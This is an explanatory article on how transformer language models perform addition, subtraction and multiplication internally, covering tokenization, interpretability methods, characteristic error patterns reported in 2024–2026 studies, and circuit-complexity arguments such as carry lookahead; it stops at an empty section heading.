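# How Transformer Language Models Calculate with Large Numbers, and What the Middle Layers Do

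## How a language model produces a number

A transformer language model is a neural network that continues a text one piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this type. Given the text "347 + 231 =", such a model usually continues with 578. It learned to add by being trained to predict text, without anyone programming in the rules of addition. Models can also subtract and multiply without writing out any steps, but their accuracy falls as the numbers grow. Researchers have looked inside the networks to find out how they calculate. In one common account, the early layers take in the problem, the middle layers do the harder part of the calculation, and the late layers prepare the output.

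### Numbers as tokens

Before a text reaches the network, a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts it into units called tokens. Each token then enters the network as a vector, a long list of numbers. Common words are usually single tokens. Numbers vary more, because developers have settled on different ways of cutting them. The number 8302080 can become any of these:

| Way of cutting | Tokens |
|---|---|
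| Groups of three from the left | 830, 208, 0 |
| Groups of three from the right | 8, 302, 080 |
| Single digits | 8, 3, 0, 2, 0, 8, 0 |

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had no clear rule for splitting numbers into tokens. A number like 710 might have its own token while 711 had none. Later developers made the splitting more regular. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 group digits in threes from the left, while Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3 use single digits. Among models with downloadable weights, the Chinese Qwen family uses single digits, and newer versions of Meta's Llama have a token for every number of one to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026).

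Grouping digits from the left misaligns the tokens by decimal place when the answer is longer than the numbers being added. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the first token of the first number, 830, begins in the millions, while the first token of the answer, 118, begins in the ten millions. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found that GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of such sums right. When they added commas to force grouping from the right, its accuracy on random additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, whatever the length of the answer, rose from 75.6% to 97.8%.

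Tokenization also determines how much of the answer the model has to produce at once. Each run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces exactly one token, which the model appends to the text before running again. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) compares how different models process 347 + 231. Llama 3 receives four tokens (347, +, 231, =) and has to produce 578 in a single pass. Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 receive eight tokens and write 5, 7 and 8 in three passes, and each later pass can use the digits already written. If all three digits can be found inside Llama 3 before it writes anything, but only one inside Mistral, the difference may be due entirely to the tokenizer.

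### Layers and the residual stream

The network is a stack of layers with the same design but different learned weights. Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights that many arithmetic studies use, has 32 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. The network keeps one vector at every token position, and each layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named this running total the residual stream and described it as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but carries information between all the layers.

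A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at a single position without access to the others. If x is the vector at one position, a layer does the following (leaving out a rescaling step):

x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer, an output step turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full equations.

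In "347 + 231 =", the vector at the equals sign starts out with no information about 347 or 231. In a standard transformer, only attention can bring information from those earlier positions to the equals sign, and *Sightline* (2026) relies on this in its method. The MLPs at the equals sign can then process that information.

Layers add to the stream without overwriting it, so one layer's contribution stays available until a later layer cancels it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) concludes that any component can influence any later one, even many layers on. This makes it harder to tell where a calculation happens. A carry computed at layer 10 may still be readable at layer 20, even if layer 20 played no part in computing it.

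Models of different sizes can be compared by relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3-8B and layer 48 of 96 in GPT-3 both have a relative depth of 0.5. The middle layers are roughly those between the first and last quarters, or about layers 8 to 24 in a model with 32.

### The school methods

Column addition runs from right to left. In 147 + 255, the units give 7 + 5 = 12, so one writes 2 and carries 1. The tens give 4 + 5 = 9, and the carry makes 10, so one writes 0 and carries 1. The hundreds give 1 + 2 = 3, and the carry makes 4, so the answer is 402.

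Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, write the rule in general form. Let t be the column sum, meaning the sum of the digits in one decimal place before any carry, and let c be the carry that comes in from the right. Then:

result digit = (t + c) mod 10

outgoing carry = (t + c) / 10, rounded down

"Mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10. The carry is always 0 or 1 when adding two numbers, but it can reach 3 when adding four.

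Subtraction can require borrowing. In 367 − 128, the units digit 7 is smaller than 8, so we borrow ten from the next column, which gives 17 − 8 = 9. The tens digit is then 6 − 2 − 1 = 3 and the hundreds digit is 3 − 1 = 2, so the answer is 239. A borrow is a carry of −1, and *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) treats it that way.

Long multiplication is a larger job. Every digit of one number meets every digit of the other, and each product belongs to a decimal place. For 23 × 47:

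- units: 3 × 7 = 21
- tens: 2 × 7 + 3 × 4 = 26
- hundreds: 2 × 4 = 8

The carries come only after this. The 21 in the ones column becomes 1 with a carry of 2. The tens then total 28, which becomes 8 with a carry of 2, and the hundreds total 10, so the result is 1,081. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager et al., 2025) points out that multiplication in any positional number system consists of sums of digit products followed by carries. The work grows quickly with the number of digits. Two four-digit numbers have sixteen digit products, four of which fall in the middle column, and the carries can have two digits. Adding the same two numbers takes four column sums, with carries of at most 1.

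### Why the first digit is hard

When a language model adds numbers, it normally writes the first digit of the sum first, because people write numbers in that order. That digit can depend on the digits in every column to its right. A person adding on paper works through those columns first, starting with the last digit.

In 4,728 + 5,271, every column adds up to 9, so nothing carries and the answer is 9,999. If the second number is 5,272 instead, the units add up to 10, the carry runs through every column, and the answer is 10,000. The first digit of the answer therefore depends on the last digits of the numbers being added. A model with single-digit tokens has to begin the first answer with 9 and the second with 1, while a model that groups digits in threes from the left has to begin them with 999 and 100. Either way, the model has to work out the whole chain of carries in the forward pass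 that produces the first token of the answer.

Lee and colleagues state this as two lemmas. Any algorithm that outputs a sum from the highest digit down needs all the digits of both numbers from the start. An algorithm that outputs the sum in reverse, from the lowest digit up, needs only the two digits in the current column and the carry at each step. But models don't necessarily learn the lower digits first. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), small transformers that learned to add four numbers mastered the higher digits before the lower ones, even when they wrote the answer in reverse.

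Long chains of carries are also rare. A column that adds up to 8 or less never passes on a carry, and one that adds up to 10 or more always does. A column that adds up to 9 passes on a carry only if it receives one from the right, and only ten of the hundred possible digit pairs add up to 9. A method that checks just the neighbouring column will therefore get the first digit right most of the time. This makes good results on random sums weak evidence that a model has a complete carry procedure, and cases like 9,999 and 10,000 are a better test.

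### Direct answers, written steps and tools

When a model answers directly, it gives the answer without writing out any steps first. An answer several tokens long still takes several forward passes, but the only intermediate results the model writes are the digits of the answer itself.

When a model uses written steps, it writes out its working before the answer. In one of the formats that Lee and colleagues used for training, the working for 128 + 367 records a digit and a carry for each column (5 and 1, then 9 and 0, then 4 and 0), followed by 495. Each recorded carry becomes input for the next pass, so no single pass has to work out the whole chain of carries. Each extra token also gives the model another run through all its layers. In tests by Kreitner and colleagues on numbers of up to 15 significant digits, more reasoning raised the share of multiplications that GPT-5 got exactly right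 from 14.2% (minimal reasoning, about 21 tokens per problem) to 97.8% (maximal reasoning, about 8,700 tokens per problem).

The remaining option is to use a calculator or a short program, which leaves the model only to set up the problem and copy the result. Bie and colleagues tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, and it still made errors when it failed to use the tool or miscopied the tool's answer.

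Most of what follows concerns direct answers, because those are the only answers the layers have to calculate on their own. It is hard to be sure that a commercial model's answer is direct. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use tools, but could not check whether any did. Studies of the internal mechanism avoid this problem by using open models, whose vectors researchers can record and change.

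### Four ways of looking inside

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read some quantity, such as the carry into the hundreds, from the vectors at a given layer. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the information is present at that layer, but this does not show that the model uses it.

Baeumel and colleagues (2026) trained small four-layer transformers on three-digit addition and probed them at the equals sign, just before the answer. When the models wrote the lowest digit first, one digit per token, the probes could read only that digit, and accuracy on the other two stayed near chance. When the models wrote the whole answer as one token, all three digits were readable by the last layer. The researchers then switched to the usual order, highest digit first, in which the first digit depends on later columns. This made the second digit partly readable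 too. Probe accuracy for it in the final layer rose from 11% to 29% in models that received single digits and from 12% to 69% in models that received whole numbers, so the models had begun to compute the second digit before writing the first. A low score is harder to interpret, because the information may be present in a form the probe cannot detect.

The logit lens applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer to show which token the model would write if the network ended there. It can miss an answer that is present in another form. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) reports that in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, probes could distinguish neighbouring sums almost perfectly from layer 19, but the logit lens ranked the correct token first only from somewhere between layers 23 and 31.

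Activation patching replaces an internal vector with the corresponding one from a different input. If inserting a vector from the run on 347 + 232 into the run on 347 + 231 changes the answer from 578 to 579, the answer depends on information in that vector. Unlike a probe, patching gives evidence of cause and effect, but the patched location may pass the information along without computing it.

Ablation means removing a component or replacing its output, for instance with zero or an average value, and measuring what the model can no longer do. Ferrando and colleagues warn that this may push the rest of the network into states that never occur in normal use, which exaggerates the measured loss of ability, and that later components sometimes compensate for the missing one, which hides the loss.

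### Two versions of the claim

Yan also takes the typical view that the core of the arithmetic emerges in the middle layers. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Yan places it between about layers 14 and 19, a relative depth of 0.44 to 0.59, where carries and sums became readable.

This view can mean two different things. The weak version is that the middle layers take part in calculation. Patching or ablation could confirm it by showing that answers depend on what those layers contribute. But the weak version would be true even if the calculation were spread evenly over the whole network, because the middle layers make up about half of it and would do about half the work.

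The strong version is that the middle layers contain a distinct calculating unit, a set of components that receives the numbers, computes the result and passes it on, while the layers before and after do other things. To support this, the effects would have to be concentrated in the middle layers and much weaker elsewhere. Damaging the unit should also hurt arithmetic far more than other abilities, such as grammar or factual recall. The weak version could easily be true without the strong one, for example if a model's middle layers did most of the arithmetic with components that also serve many other tasks.

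## How accurate models are, and what their mistakes look like

Both versions of the claim are about the inside of the network, but a model's wrong answers also provide some evidence. They show which parts of a calculation the model gets wrong and which it still gets right. Researchers can collect them from any model, including commercial ones whose internal vectors they cannot record.

### Adding long numbers

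Bie and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B on 100 random pairs of numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits, using the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They counted a response as correct if any number in it matched the sum. Even with this lenient grading, the accuracy of every model working without code fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already got a noticeable share of the sums wrong at 20 digits. Some of these models can reason in hidden steps before they answer, so their scores may be higher than if they had answered directly.

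Most errors are of two kinds. One is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted by one or more decimal places. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a sum shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass that test about 0.002% of the time.

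The other kind of mistake is a wrong carry from a borderline column, one that adds up to 9 or 10 including any incoming carry. In 11 + 19 = 30, the units add up to 10, and a model that misses the carry begins its answer with 2. In 10 + 19 = 29, the units add up to 9, and a model that carries anyway begins its answer with 3.

Misalignment and borderline carries together explained 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The lowest share was 55.6%, for Gemma 3 27B. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly got carries wrong, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Some of the remaining errors were answers at least 1.5 times as long as the true sum.

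Misaligned digits and wrong carries are failures of different operations. To line up two numbers, a model has to find the matching digit elsewhere in the text, and only attention can retrieve it. A wrong carry can happen even when every digit is in its proper column. A model that adds individual digits well can therefore still fail at a long sum.

Misalignment also depends on the tokenizer. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. It groups digits in threes from the left, so a 12-digit number fills four tokens exactly, while a 13-digit number needs a fifth token for its last digit. Bie and colleagues found that as numbers grew longer, the misalignment rate followed a three-digit cycle in GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which all group digits in threes. They didn't find this cycle in the Gemini and Gemma models, which give each digit its own token.

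The size of the shift fits this explanation. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often misaligned numbers by three places, and the Gemini and Gemma models by one, which in each case is the width of one full token. The models with single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors overall, so longer tokens are not necessarily worse.

### More carries, more chances to fail

Wrong carries follow a simpler pattern. Suppose a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p, regardless of how it did on the others. If a sum contains n borderline carries, the chance of getting all of them right is:

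P(correct) = (1 − p)ⁿ

About one column in five is borderline, so a 75-digit sum has about 15 such columns. If p, the chance of an error in each borderline column, is 2%, the model has a 0.98¹⁵ chance of getting all 15 right, or about 74%. For a 20-digit sum with four borderline columns, the chance is about 92%.

To test the formula, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 borderline carries and counted how many of these carries a model got right before its first carry error. The counts were often close to those expected if errors were independent, most clearly for Gemma 3 27B. Several models were less likely to fail at the last borderline carry than the formula predicts.

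If errors are independent, long sums can be harder simply because they contain more places to make the same mistake. In that case, a model's failure at 75 digits is not evidence that it has too few layers for a long calculation. But the test covered only sums with 15 borderline carries, so it does not show that p stays the same at other lengths.

In a later test, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026, *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning*) gave open models 100 random sums at each length. With its reasoning mode switched off, Qwen3-32B got 26% of direct answers right at 35 digits and 13% at 50. This roughly fits a constant risk of error per column, since a risk that gives 26% at 35 digits would give about 15% at 50. The match doesn't show what kind of error the model makes, because any kind with a constant risk per column would produce the same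 pattern.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Tests of newer models have mostly used multiplication, and the best newer models do far better, as described below.

### Carries as noisy rounding

Confusing 9 with 10 is an odd mistake for a model to make, because a program that follows the school method works with whole digits and would be no more likely to get these columns wrong than any others. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that language models estimate the carry on a continuous scale and then round it down. If so, a small error in the estimate would matter only near a whole number.

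Their main experiment tested Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model that tokenizes each digit separately, on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The carry in such a sum can be 0, 1 or 2. The model had to give its answer directly after the equals sign, and the researchers stopped each answer at the first wrong digit so no error could result from an earlier one. The model got 86.3% of digits right but only 28.1% of whole answers. At the fifth digit, which the researchers studied most closely, 93% of errors were off by one.

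The central quantity in their account is the carry potential, Φ. To calculate it for a given column, one takes the column sums to its right, divides the nearest by 10, the next by 100 and so on, and adds the results:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the column one place to the right, r₂ is the sum of the column two places to the right, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. The carry potential for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. Adding everything to the right of the hundreds, 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, and dividing by 100 gives the same number.

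Wen and colleagues assume that the model works with a noisy version of this number:

estimated potential = Φ + ε

carry used = estimated potential, rounded down

The noise ε follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, and Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z, then:

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

The first term covers carries that come out too low, and the second covers those that come out too high. The best fit for Qwen3-4B was σ ≈ 0.05. With that value, the chance of an error is practically zero at a potential of 1.51, about 2% at 0.90 and about 34% at 0.98. The predicted error rate changes steeply when the potential is near a whole number and is flat in between. The measured rate of off-by-one errors followed this curve fairly well (R² = 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

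For example, in one problem from their data, the model had to add 651,507,672,825, 369,229,089,834 and 294,552,136,401. It wrote the first six digits correctly, then a 9 in the millions place, where the answer has an 8. The digits in that column add up to 18. The parts of the numbers to the right of it add up to 899,060, which gives a carry potential of 0.90. Because this is below 1, nothing should carry, but the model wrote the digit that a carry of 1 would produce.

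The account also covers the borderline carries that Bie and colleagues counted. With only two numbers to add, the next column comes to 9 or 10 exactly when the carry potential is at least 0.9 and below 1.1.

More addends made the estimate worse. The fitted noise rose from 0.05 with three numbers to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five. At 0.25, the error rate is about 5% even for a potential of 1.5, which is as far as possible from any whole number. Wen and colleagues found the same kind of curve in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. But errors in the first and last digits of the answer follow different patterns.

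A model that looked only one column ahead would fail mainly near whole numbers, as would one that rounded a noisy estimate, so the curve alone does not prove that models round. Two-number sums in which the next column contains, say, 5 + 5 could help distinguish the two explanations. Looking one column ahead is enough to settle that carry, but a noisy estimate could still miss it. Bie and colleagues group these cases with columns whose digits add up to 9, where the carry depends on digits further right, so their totals can't be used to tell which explanation is correct.

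### Correct digits behind wrong answers

Wen and colleagues also trained probes on the final layer of Qwen3-4B, at the position where the model was about to write the fifth digit of the answer.

| What the probe had to read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The digit the model was about to write | 98.8% |
| The last digit of the column sum | 98.6% |
| The incoming carry | 96.8% |
| The correct digit | 94.9% |
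| The carry potential, rounded down | 92.1% |
| Whether the model's digit was right | 82.4% |

The probe's 94.9% accuracy for the correct digit is high partly because the model usually writes the correct digit anyway. Replacing the model's digits with the probe's is a stricter test. This corrected 31.7% of the wrong digits and left 97.7% of the right ones unchanged. A probe recovered column sums much more reliably, picking the exact sum out of 28 possible values 89.4% of the time on a set in which half of the model's digits were wrong.

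The researchers used this to correct answers while the model was writing them. One probe reads the last digit of the column sum, and another estimates the carry potential. If the column sum ends in 5 and the estimate is 1.51, the carry must be 1 and the digit must be 6. If the model is about to write 7, the method replaces it with 6. When the estimate is close to a whole number, the method allows two possible carries. With a tolerance of 0.1, an estimate of 1.95 allows a carry of 1 or 2, so the method leaves either 6 or 7 unchanged.

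With the tolerance, the two-probe method raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6% and the share of correct whole answers from 28.1% to 32.4%. Without it, the method corrected more of the wrong digits (44.4% instead of 30.5%) but made so many correct digits wrong that whole-answer accuracy fell to 23.2%. In Qwen3-8B, replacing digits with a probe's reading raised whole-answer accuracy from 56.3% to 64.4%, while the two-probe method raised it only to 57.1%.

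Carries caused more errors than column sums. The researchers got 96.0% of digits right when they combined the column-sum probe's output with the true carry, but only 90.5% when they combined the carry probe's output with the true column sum. This agrees with the noisy-rounding account, in which the model adds the column correctly but misjudges the carry from the right. However, the probes in the correction experiments were small neural networks trained on the true values, so they may have completed a calculation that the model left unfinished.

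The researchers also tried to change the carry directly. Among cases with the same column sum, they took the difference between the average final-layer vector when the model correctly wrote 4 and the average when it correctly wrote 5. Pushing a vector along this difference switched the digit, and cases near a whole number needed a smaller push. But the push was along the direction from writing 4 to writing 5 and came just before the output step, so it would probably have changed the digit even if the model had no separate estimate of the carry.

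Probes could read almost nothing about the current digit until layer 24 of 36, a relative depth of 0.67, which is towards the end of the middle layers. The column sum, the carry potential and the correct digit all became readable at about that layer. The logit lens could not read the digit until around layer 30. Carry information appeared most sharply in the output of attention, which moves information between positions, so layer 24 may be where the information arrives rather than where the model computes it.

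### Multiplication fails differently

The best models of 2026 can multiply four-digit numbers almost without error when they answer directly. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of the products right and Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3%, but GLM-4.7 got only 31.5%.

When models calculate with much longer numbers, they may do more than answer directly. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test of 67 models updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 solved all seven problems on all five attempts. The largest problem was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789.

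*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) measures a problem's difficulty by its arithmetic load, which is the total number of digits multiplied by the number of nonzero digits. The load is 4 × 4 = 16 for 47 × 36, and 64 for two four-digit numbers without zeros. According to the paper's fitted curves, accuracy on typed problems falls to 50% at a load of 53 for GPT-4o, 69 for GPT-5.4 and 70 for Grok 4.20. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100 and began to fail only near 360, the load of two ten-digit numbers that contain two zeros in total. It also produced at least ten times as much text as the other models, so it was clearly not answering directly.

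Balter and colleagues explain the decline with the same formula that Bie and colleagues used for carries. If each small operation fails independently with probability p, the chance of a correct product is (1 − p) to the power of the number of operations. Multiplication takes many more operations than addition, so its accuracy falls at much shorter lengths.

In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested whether noisy rounding also explains mistakes in multiplication. They gave five small models 16,991 problems, ranging from one digit times one digit to three digits times four digits. The set included every pair up to two digits times two digits and random samples of larger pairs. The models saw only the problem and an equals sign and could write at most ten tokens, which left almost no room for intermediate steps.

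| Model | Correct products | Wrong tens digits with the right parity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

For products of two two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, the bathtub curve did not fit. The best version had an R² of −1.74, which means it fitted worse than a flat line at the average error rate. One reason may be the size of the carries. In 99 × 99, the tens column contains 81 + 81 = 162 and the units column contains 81, which gives a carry potential of about 17. When adding three numbers, the carry potential always stays below 3. The model could still use a similar rounding process for multiplication without producing such a clean curve.

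The tens digits give a stronger reason to doubt it. Qwen3.5-2B got 3,542 of them wrong, and 92.7% of the wrong digits had the same parity as the correct one (both even or both odd). If the correct digit was 8, the model was likely to write 6 or 4 and unlikely to write 7 or 9. Four of the nine possible wrong digits have the right parity, so random guessing would give 44.4%. An off-by-one error always changes the parity, so at most 7.3% of these mistakes can be the kind that Wen and colleagues found in addition.

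The model has to do some calculation to get this parity right. In 23 × 47, whether the tens digit is even depends on both the column sum of 26 and the carry of 2 from the units. Qwen3.5-2B therefore seems to keep part of the result of both steps even when it writes the wrong digit. Bolton and colleagues suggest that this may be because models encode numbers using waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so a model could retain parity when it loses finer information.

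The effect may be specific to Qwen models. When Llama and Gemma got a digit wrong, its parity was right only about as often as chance. Llama normally reads up to three digits as one token, but putting spaces between the digits did not produce the effect either. Bolton and colleagues point out that these two models may be too inaccurate to show it. That explanation is not fully convincing, because Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of products of two three-digit numbers right, yet 91% of its wrong hundreds digits had the right parity.

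In the highest columns of the longest products, Qwen3.5-2B's errors looked more like those in addition. In the ten thousands column, 64% of errors were off by one, and in the hundred thousands column, 85% were, although only the largest problems have digits in these columns. A model may therefore make different kinds of mistakes in different parts of the same answer.

### Subtraction and the missing minus sign

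Subtraction adds a difficulty that has little to do with carries. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compares addition and subtraction in eight pretrained models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further to follow instructions. Most of the tests used numbers that fit in a single token, which are 0 to 9 for Qwen3 and Gemma 2, and 0 to 999 for Llama 3 and OLMo 2. The first number was larger in half of the problems, and the second was larger in the other half.

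Qwen3-8B got almost 100% of the additions right but only about 57% of the subtractions. OLMo-2-32B scored over 99% on addition and about 56% on subtraction. Nearly all of the difference came from problems with a negative answer. Qwen3-8B was almost perfect on subtractions with a positive answer, but its accuracy was below 5% on those with a negative answer. The models did no better when the researchers wrote a − b as −b + a.

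The table shows results for negative answers only. Instruction tuning is further training in responding to requests.

| Model | Pretrained | Pretrained, ignoring the sign | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.3% | 24.9% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.7% | 33.8% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.1% | 33.5% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.2% | 49.1% | 99.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 3.7% | 95.6% | 99.5% |
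| OLMo-2-32B | 13.7% | 96.6% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4% | 36.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.4% | 72.4% | 100% |

The OLMo models usually found the right number but left out the minus sign, so they would answer 3 − 8 with 5. For the other models, the missing sign explained only part of the failure at first. After seeing five solved examples in the prompt, all eight models gave the right number at least 87% of the time, ignoring the sign, but most still left out the minus sign. Qwen3-8B, for example, was correct 96.4% of the time ignoring the sign, but only 4.9% of the time when the sign had to be right too.

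Probes on the final layer could tell positive from negative results with over 99% accuracy in all three models that Jobanputra and colleagues examined, so the information needed for the sign was present inside the models. But a probe only has to detect which of the two input numbers is larger, and the model may represent that comparison without connecting it to the minus sign.

Instruction tuning brought accuracy on negative answers to between 88% and 100%. OLMo 2's tuning data included subtractions with negative answers, which may explain part of the gain. The tuned models could also write up to 500 tokens, while the pretrained ones could write only 20, so some of the improvement may have come from writing out the steps. Still, the pretrained models' success with the digits suggests that they can carry out most of a subtraction and fail when they turn the result into text.

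### What mistakes can and cannot reveal

Mistakes help rule out explanations of how a model calculates, more than correct answers do, because many procedures can produce a correct answer. For example, a model that reliably followed the school method would not make more errors when a column totals 10 than when it totals 14. Similarly, off-by-one carries cannot explain wrong tens digits that have the correct parity.

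Barman and colleagues make this point with an argument from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, their past sums fit both ordinary addition and an invented operation called "quus", which gives the usual sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Only sums with larger numbers could distinguish the two, and however many sums one checks, some other rule will fit them all. Similarly, a model's success at sums of up to 20 digits does not show that it has learned a method that works at any length.

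The steps a model writes down do not necessarily show how it reached its answer. Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B an explicit rule for column addition and asked it to record every step. At 35 digits it got 39% of the answers right, compared with 26% when it answered directly. Yet none of its recorded calculations was correct from beginning to end, so the written procedure did not produce the correct answers. The model wrote the right carry in only 49.4% of steps, about as often as if it had always written the same carry.

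A wrong digit alone is not enough to identify which layer failed. The same error can occur because an early layer fetched the wrong digit, a middle layer miscalculated the carry, or a late layer turned a correct result into the wrong token.

Probes can narrow this down, but reading a carry from a model's vectors is easier than showing that the model uses it. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could read carries from vectors throughout the layers of Olmo-3-7B while it added numbers with written working. Dalton then took 64 pairs of sums with opposite carries into one column and swapped the internal vectors at layer 27, just before the model worked out that column. If those vectors had controlled the carry, the swap should have changed one digit of the answer and left the rest the same. This never happened, and a method that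 learned which part of a vector to swap succeeded in at most 12.5% of cases. The model may spread its carries over many places, or Dalton may have changed the wrong vectors.

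## How many layers arithmetic needs in theory

Adding two 75-digit numbers by the school method takes 75 steps in a row, but Llama-3-8B has only 32 layers in which to compute the first digits of the answer. If each layer could handle only one column, the model could not add numbers this long. Circuit complexity, the branch of theoretical computer science that studies this kind of limit, shows that the columns can be computed in parallel.

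### Steps that have to follow one another

In this field, a circuit is a network of simple operations called gates. Each gate takes 1s and 0s as input and outputs a 1 or a 0. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output.

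Size measures the total work, and depth measures how many steps must happen one after another. Adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven additions in a row. Adding them in pairs also takes seven additions, but the first four can happen at once, then the next two, then the last one, which reduces the depth from seven to three.

Each transformer layer processes all token positions in parallel, but it cannot start until the previous layer has finished. A 32-layer model therefore performs 32 sequential rounds of attention and MLP for every token it writes, whether the problem is 3 + 4 or a sum of 75-digit numbers. A longer problem only increases the number of positions processed in each round.

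### Finding all the carries at once

In the 1800s, Charles Babbage designed a mechanism to work out carries in advance in his calculating machines. The modern version of this idea, carry lookahead, speeds up addition in computer hardware.

Number the columns from the right, starting with 0, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two digits in column i. Each column has two properties that depend only on its own digits:

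gᵢ = 1 if aᵢ + bᵢ is 10 or more (the column generates a carry)

pᵢ = 1 if aᵢ + bᵢ is exactly 9 (the column propagates a carry)

Otherwise gᵢ and pᵢ are 0. If cᵢ is the carry into column i, with c₀ = 0, then the carry into the next column is:

cᵢ₊₁ = gᵢ OR (pᵢ AND cᵢ)

In this form, each carry still depends on the one before. But one can replace c₁ in the formula for c₂ with its own formula, then do the same for c₃ and c₄:

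c₁ = g₀

c₂ = g₁ OR (p₁ AND g₀)

c₃ = g₂ OR (p₂ AND g₁) OR (p₂ AND p₁ AND g₀)

c₄ = g₃ OR (p₃ AND g₂) OR (p₃ AND p₂ AND g₁) OR (p₃ AND p₂ AND p₁ AND g₀)

No carry appears on the right-hand side any more, so a circuit can work out all four at the same time. For 2,758 + 4,246 = 7,004, the values are:

| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column sum | 6 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| Generates a carry (g) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
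| Propagates a carry (p) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Incoming carry (c) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result digit | 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The carry into the thousands is 1 because the units generate a carry and the tens and hundreds both propagate it (p₂ AND p₁ AND g₀). The circuit finds this carry without first computing the carries into the tens and hundreds. It takes the same number of steps for 400 digits as for four, computing the column sums with their g and p values, then all the AND terms, then the ORs, and finally the result digits.

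Longer numbers need a wider circuit instead. The four carries above take 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 terms, and 100 columns take 5,050. The gates also need more inputs, up to 100 for the AND gate that handles the longest chain in a 100-digit sum. If gates could have only two inputs, an AND of 64 values would take six rounds, and the circuit's depth would grow with the logarithm of the number of digits.

Addition therefore belongs to AC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using NOT gates and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. Polynomial size means that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

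*How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer design based on carry lookahead. Attention first copies every digit to the position where the model is about to write. MLPs then compute all the column sums, carries and result digits, and a last step selects the next digit to write. The design has three blocks, but it would probably take more than three ordinary layers because the second block does several calculations in sequence. The model writes the highest digit first and repeats the whole calculation for each digit, without using the digits it has already written.

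### Why multiplication needs counting

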